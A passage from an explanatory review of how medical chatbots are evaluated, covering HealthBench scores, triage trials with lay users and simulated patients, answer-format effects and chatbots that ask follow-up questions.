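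By contrast, OpenAI reports a HealthBench score of 58.3 for GPT-6 Astra, a later and more capable model. The length adjustment explains almost none of the difference, since Astra scored 56.9 without it. Vishwanath and colleagues used only conversations with a single user message, turned on search tools and had three LLMs vote on each criterion. Choices like these probably account for much of the 30-point gap, so a HealthBench score is hard to interpret without details of the test setup.

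The peer reviewers of the comparison also raised the problem of contamination. Both benchmarks are public, so newer models may have been trained on the questions. One reviewer thought it highly likely that OpenAI had used inside knowledge of HealthBench when it developed later GPT models.

Vishwanath and colleagues responded with a private set of 100 questions that clinicians had asked an AI system at NYU Langone, a New York health system. Twelve clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, and again preferred the general-purpose models. Because the questions were private, contamination is unlikely to explain that ranking. The researchers now treat these ratings as their main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary. But the new questions came from professionals, who know which details matter, so the ratings are a poor guide to how the same models would do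 with the public. Simon Spichak, a journalist who covered the dispute for JMIR, also notes a lack of real-world data on whether either kind of tool improves patients' outcomes.

OpenAI believes the best models are approaching a "noise ceiling" on HealthBench, above which differences in score come more from inconsistent criteria and grading than from better replies. GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.3 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On HealthBench Consensus, a subset that uses criteria several physicians validated, all five models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 95.1 and 95.6.

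Physicians' own judgments are one source of noise. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 94.1% of the cases in the data OpenAI collected to check the grading had judgments from exactly two physicians. When the two disagreed, no majority could settle the right grade.

OpenAI now recommends a later version, HealthBench Professional, for measuring progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 on it, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot, and OpenAI released it alongside a product for them, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. It may well measure medical ability better than the original HealthBench, but it is less like the situation of someone at home with a stomach ache.

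### Before the patient has described the problem

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that most tests begin after someone has turned a vague complaint into a clear medical case. They call the distance between the complaint and the case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history, and diagnosis depends heavily on it. In a 1975 study they cite, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched their final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients.

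To test models at this earlier stage, the researchers wrote four cases that open with a short message that suggests a harmless problem. In one, the patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and only later mentions a "sugar problem" and a skipped shot. The patient has diabetes, and the vomiting could be a sign of ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin.

The team ran the four cases on three models in July 2026. In nine of the 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. After the team added a general instruction to ask the most important questions first, the number fell to zero.

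The models did not always ask better questions when the order was better. In a separate set of conversations, an LLM playing the vomiting patient revealed facts only when the model asked for them, except that the script required it to mention the skipped insulin eventually. Before that, diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. Once the patient mentioned the insulin, all the models recognized the danger. As in the Oxford study, they had lacked facts about the patient more than medical knowledge.

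The experiment is a demonstration, with one run per case and model, no human patients and no harmless cases for comparison. Hua and colleagues stress that the models' final advice was usually cautious either way, so the results do not show that chatbots usually miss emergencies. But they do identify the model's questions as something a benchmark could score directly, starting from the patient's vague first message.

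A better opening message would test whether a model can get the facts out of a patient, but it would still leave out part of what happened in Oxford. Only a person's final decision shows whether they took in the advice.

### Testing with users

Bean and colleagues recommend that developers, policymakers and regulators use tests with human users as a basis for evaluating how well models interact with people, before any deployment in patient care. They expect newer and specialized models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users will benefit or whether the gap between benchmark scores and users' results will grow.

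Such tests need not be very expensive. Payments to the Oxford participants came to about £2,900 in all, and data collection took less than eight weeks. The doctors' time, the software and the recruitment platform would add to the cost, but the total is probably small for a company that trains its own models. Repeating the tests is a bigger obstacle, because developers change their models often and could not easily run a new trial for every update. They would have to decide which changes were large enough to require one.

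Benchmarks are much better suited to frequent checks than studies with human participants. McKinney and colleagues point out that they give an early signal of what a model can do and make models easy to compare. A developer can run the same questions after every update and notice if a model has stopped recommending emergency care for a suspected brain hemorrhage. Benchmarks can also rule a model out before recruitment begins. Llama 3's disposition score of under 50%, even when given the full case, would have been grounds for excluding it from the Oxford study.

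## Whether the result holds in other trials and for newer models

In a New York Times article reprinted by The Star, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had since phased out the model tested in the study and that ChatGPT's current models answer health questions significantly better. According to OpenAI's internal data, many newer models are far less likely to make things up or to make mistakes in potentially urgent situations, and current ones are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Meta did not respond to the Times.

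The Oxford researchers consider it unclear whether newer models will help users, and OpenAI's figures can't settle this because they measure the models' replies, not what users decide. Asking more follow-up questions could draw out more details of the case, but it would probably do less about the larger loss in the Oxford study, which occurred between the conversation and the user's final answer. The "six times" figure is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. An increase from 2% to 12% of replies would make little difference to most users, while an increase from 15% to 90% would change nearly every conversation.

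The best test would be to repeat the Oxford experiment with current models. No such trial has turned up, so the evidence comes from studies that share only part of the Oxford design.

### Trials with lay users

Five months before the Oxford team began collecting data, a German trial found no benefit from ChatGPT when people chose a level of care. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, randomly assigned 600 people to advice from ChatGPT or from Ada, a symptom checker app that suggests possible causes and a level of care. Each person read one of 27 scenarios, based on descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care, then saw the advice and chose again. As in the Oxford study, the outcome was the participants' decision.

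The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT (54.8% before and 54.2% after). Most of Ada's gain came from cases that needed only self-care, where correct decisions rose from 13.1% to 36.9%. With ChatGPT, correct decisions in these cases fell from 16.3% to 8.1%, because its advice tended to make people more cautious. That caution may have helped in emergencies, where correct decisions rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, but these percentages fit a group of only 22 people, and the change was not significant. Whether a cautious chatbot helps therefore depends on the mix of cases. Participants in the Oxford study tended to choose care that was not urgent enough, so some extra caution would have been useful there.

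The researchers pasted the whole scenario into ChatGPT, had three people enter the symptoms into Ada, and showed participants the results, so the participants never used either tool themselves. Users leaving out details therefore can't explain why ChatGPT didn't help. Ada may have done better than it would in practice, where people enter their own symptoms.

In separate interviews, 24 people used the tools themselves. One was fairly sure that a case was not urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. Some found it helpful that Ada gave a rough likelihood for each cause, such as 4 out of 100 people, and missed this in ChatGPT. Oxford participants also struggled to choose among a chatbot's suggestions, and a likelihood might have helped them. But Kopka and colleagues had no group using a search engine, and their version of ChatGPT was older than GPT-4o. Their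 trial supports the Oxford result on disposition but did not test OpenAI's reply.

A Chinese trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (NCT07250516), comes much closer to the Oxford design. Its registry entry describes 6,360 adults who used either a DeepSeek model (v3 or r1) or a search engine. Each read one of 48 short scenarios. Both before and after using the tool, they listed up to three possible causes in order of likelihood and chose one of four levels of care. The team also gave the scenarios to four models and 33 physicians. The limit of three ranked causes would allow a fairer comparison with the models alone than Oxford's open-ended lists.

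Huazhong University of Science and Technology completed the trial on 1 July 2025. The registry entry gives no results, and no paper reporting them has been found. The team excluded people who finished in under 180 seconds in the search group and under 360 seconds in the DeepSeek group. Chatting may take longer, but the higher limit could also remove more careless participants from the DeepSeek group and make DeepSeek look better than it was.

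### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 960 responses collected within days of the launch. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 cases, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a misleading comment, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious. Three physicians set the correct answers on a four-level scale from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

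Half of the cases had a single correct level. Among these, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. It was right in 93.0% of cases where the patient should see a doctor within weeks and 76.9% where the visit should be within 24 to 48 hours. It was right in only 35.2% of the cases that needed no doctor, and its errors there were mostly recommendations for a routine visit. It was right in 48.4% of emergencies and recommended care that was not urgent enough in the other 52%.

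The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, all about two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, the model wrote that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, an early sign of poor breathing, but that this did not prove respiratory failure. The team also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection), and ChatGPT Health under-triaged in none of the 128 responses. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general. The errors may point to a weakness with illnesses that are dangerous because of how they are likely to develop, but two examples are not enough to establish that.

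ChatGPT Health also reacted to details that should not have mattered. In one case of suicidal thoughts, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal lab results.

The test had no human users, so it is most comparable to the part of the Oxford study that tested the models alone. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would do no better, because they give the chatbot less complete information. That is plausible, but real users can also answer a chatbot's questions, and the test did not allow the chatbot to ask any.

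### How the answer format changes the result

The exam-style prompt in that test required a letter from A to D and a confidence score, restricted the model to the information in the message, and told it to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much these rules mattered. In an earlier version of the paper, they blamed the format instead of the models' ability, but they narrowed that claim after a second experiment gave a different result.

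The first experiment tested five models on the researchers' own 17 scenarios. Accuracy was 63.6% under the exam rules and 70.1% when the models replied freely to messages written as a patient might write them. The difference was much larger in one asthma case. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it could write its own answer. GPT-5.2 went from 4 to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Apart from having to pick a letter, no single rule, including the ban on questions, had a comparably large effect.

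In the second experiment, the researchers gave six models the 60 original cases and varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately. They counted an answer as accurate if it fell within the range the original physicians had accepted.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accurate, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the exam rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
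| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time, the models under-triaged emergencies more often when they answered in their own words than when they had to choose a letter. Requiring a letter clearly caused failures in the first experiment's asthma case, but it can't explain the 52% in general.

The free-text answers were also less alarming than they seem from the 50% figure. Every answer counted as under-triage fell into the 24-to-48-hour category, but the models usually told these patients to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without lab results, they typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, and going to the emergency department if the values were high or the patient couldn't check. The two LLMs that graded the answers were told to score only the main recommendation, so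 they ignored the conditions attached to it.

Whether advice like this is safe depends on what the patient does with it. A patient with no ketone test at home would have to notice that the last condition applied and then go to the hospital. Oxford participants might well have missed such a condition, but neither team tested this advice with people.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region. A clinician on their team also disagreed that the asthma case was necessarily an emergency, because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Some of the 52% may therefore reflect disagreement between doctors. The two papers still give reason for concern about OpenAI's reply, because in most variants of the asthma case a 2026 health product gave less urgent advice than three physicians thought safe.

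### Chatbots that ask more questions

Follow-up questions help only if users answer them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, a Google Research study, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 33 people while they asked chatbots about their own health. In the first round, all ten participants answered questions from a chatbot that waited several turns before giving its answer, and eight preferred it to one that answered immediately. In the second round, a chatbot gave long answers with its questions in varying places, and only one of ten participants answered any of them directly. Some had not noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. A sixfold increase in follow-up questions could therefore achieve little if the questions come at the end of a long reply.

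The team then built a context-seeking chatbot, the "Wayfinding AI", which shows its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another. 130 US adults used it and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash in random order, again with their own health questions. The Wayfinding AI asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the standard model. Participants rated it as more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. Sayres and colleagues collected participants' ratings but did not check whether they understood their problem correctly or chose suitable care. The layout also differed between the two chatbots, so the clarifying questions may not fully explain the higher ratings.

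*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a model that asks questions can get an accurate picture from real patients. In the study, 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE, a Google system that takes a medical history, before an urgent care appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the patient's final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the top three included it in 75%.

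The Boston result is about AMIE's accuracy, not the patients' decisions. Clinic staff had already determined that none of the patients needed emergency care, and all had an appointment. A physician watched every chat and talked to the patient afterwards to correct any errors. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients understood their condition better than they would have after a web search.

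Google's largest trial in this area, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), had a comparison group. It tested a chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment by asking about their situation, explaining what to expect, and building a list of questions for the doctor. The comparison group used a chatbot with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only minimal instructions. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the trial, which ran in the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026.

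| Outcome | Type | Preparation chatbot | Control chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt prepared for the visit | User rating | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Confident about what to ask | User rating | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Preparation was comprehensive | Clinician rating | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Advice was medically safe | Clinician rating | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| Raised the prepared topics at the visit | Self-reported action | 71.7% | 69.2% |

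The first three differences were statistically significant and the last two were not. Because both chatbots used the same model, the gains came from the instructions, which suggests that developers can improve a health chatbot without waiting for a better model. But only one outcome measured what people did afterward, and it included just the 59 people who had seen a doctor by the time they answered a survey two weeks later. Only 13 of them were in the control group, and the sample was far too small to detect a modest effect. The participants had also already decided to see a doctor, so the trial could not test the choice that Oxford participants found hard.

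Many people dropped out, and only 802 of the 5,960 randomized had a conversation that the team could analyze. The surveys about feeling prepared cover 460 of the 866 conversations. By that stage, the two groups differed somewhat. In the preparation group, 35.2% of conversations were about a specialist appointment, compared with 22.7% in the control group. The main results held when Tan and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but the adjustment can't account for unrecorded reasons for leaving.

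They also found no significant correlation between users' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. This finding and the GPT-4o users' approval in the Oxford study are both reasons not to rely on satisfaction scores, including those for the Wayfinding AI.

### Do recent models recover what users leave out?

In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 20 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with simulated patients. The health part has 200 cases with an average of 27 facts each, such as symptoms, medications and test results. The same patient appears in several versions, some of which volunteer information and know medical terms, while others are private, short of time and unlikely to offer details. The researchers measured what share of the facts came out in the conversation.

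It ranged from 37% to 72%, depending on the model. On average, the models obtained about 68% of the facts from the forthcoming patients and about 52% from the reticent ones. Recent models therefore still depend heavily on what the user volunteers. The test allowed up to 20 replies, so they could have asked for more, but the average conversation had between four and five.

Newer models did not always obtain more of the medical history. GPT-6 Astra obtained 64% of the facts, but GPT-6 Sol obtained only 37%, compared with 62% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol nevertheless scored 98.5 out of 100 for meeting the needs that patients expressed, so a model can apparently meet nearly all of those needs and still miss most of the history.

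A good doctor would not need all 27 facts, and no doctors took the test for comparison, so these percentages should not be read as grades. The simulated patients may also have been too cooperative. Even the reticent ones had to answer a direct question if they knew the answer, whereas most people in Google's second round of interviews ignored the chatbot's questions. An LLM, usually GPT-6 Luna, played the patients and graded the conversations. The Oxford team found that its own simulated patients poorly predicted how people would do. Deng and colleagues provide good evidence that conversations with recent models leave out many facts, but not good evidence of how much this would harm a real user's decision.

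A trial now recruiting, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, should provide more direct evidence. Lay people will use either a structured LLM interface or a standard one, and the researchers will compare how accurately the two groups identify the condition and choose the level of care. The structured interface is meant to address both problems seen in the Oxford study, incomplete descriptions of symptoms and poor interpretation of the advice. However, the trial doesn't compare it with ordinary sources, so the structured interface could outperform the standard one and still be no better than a web search.
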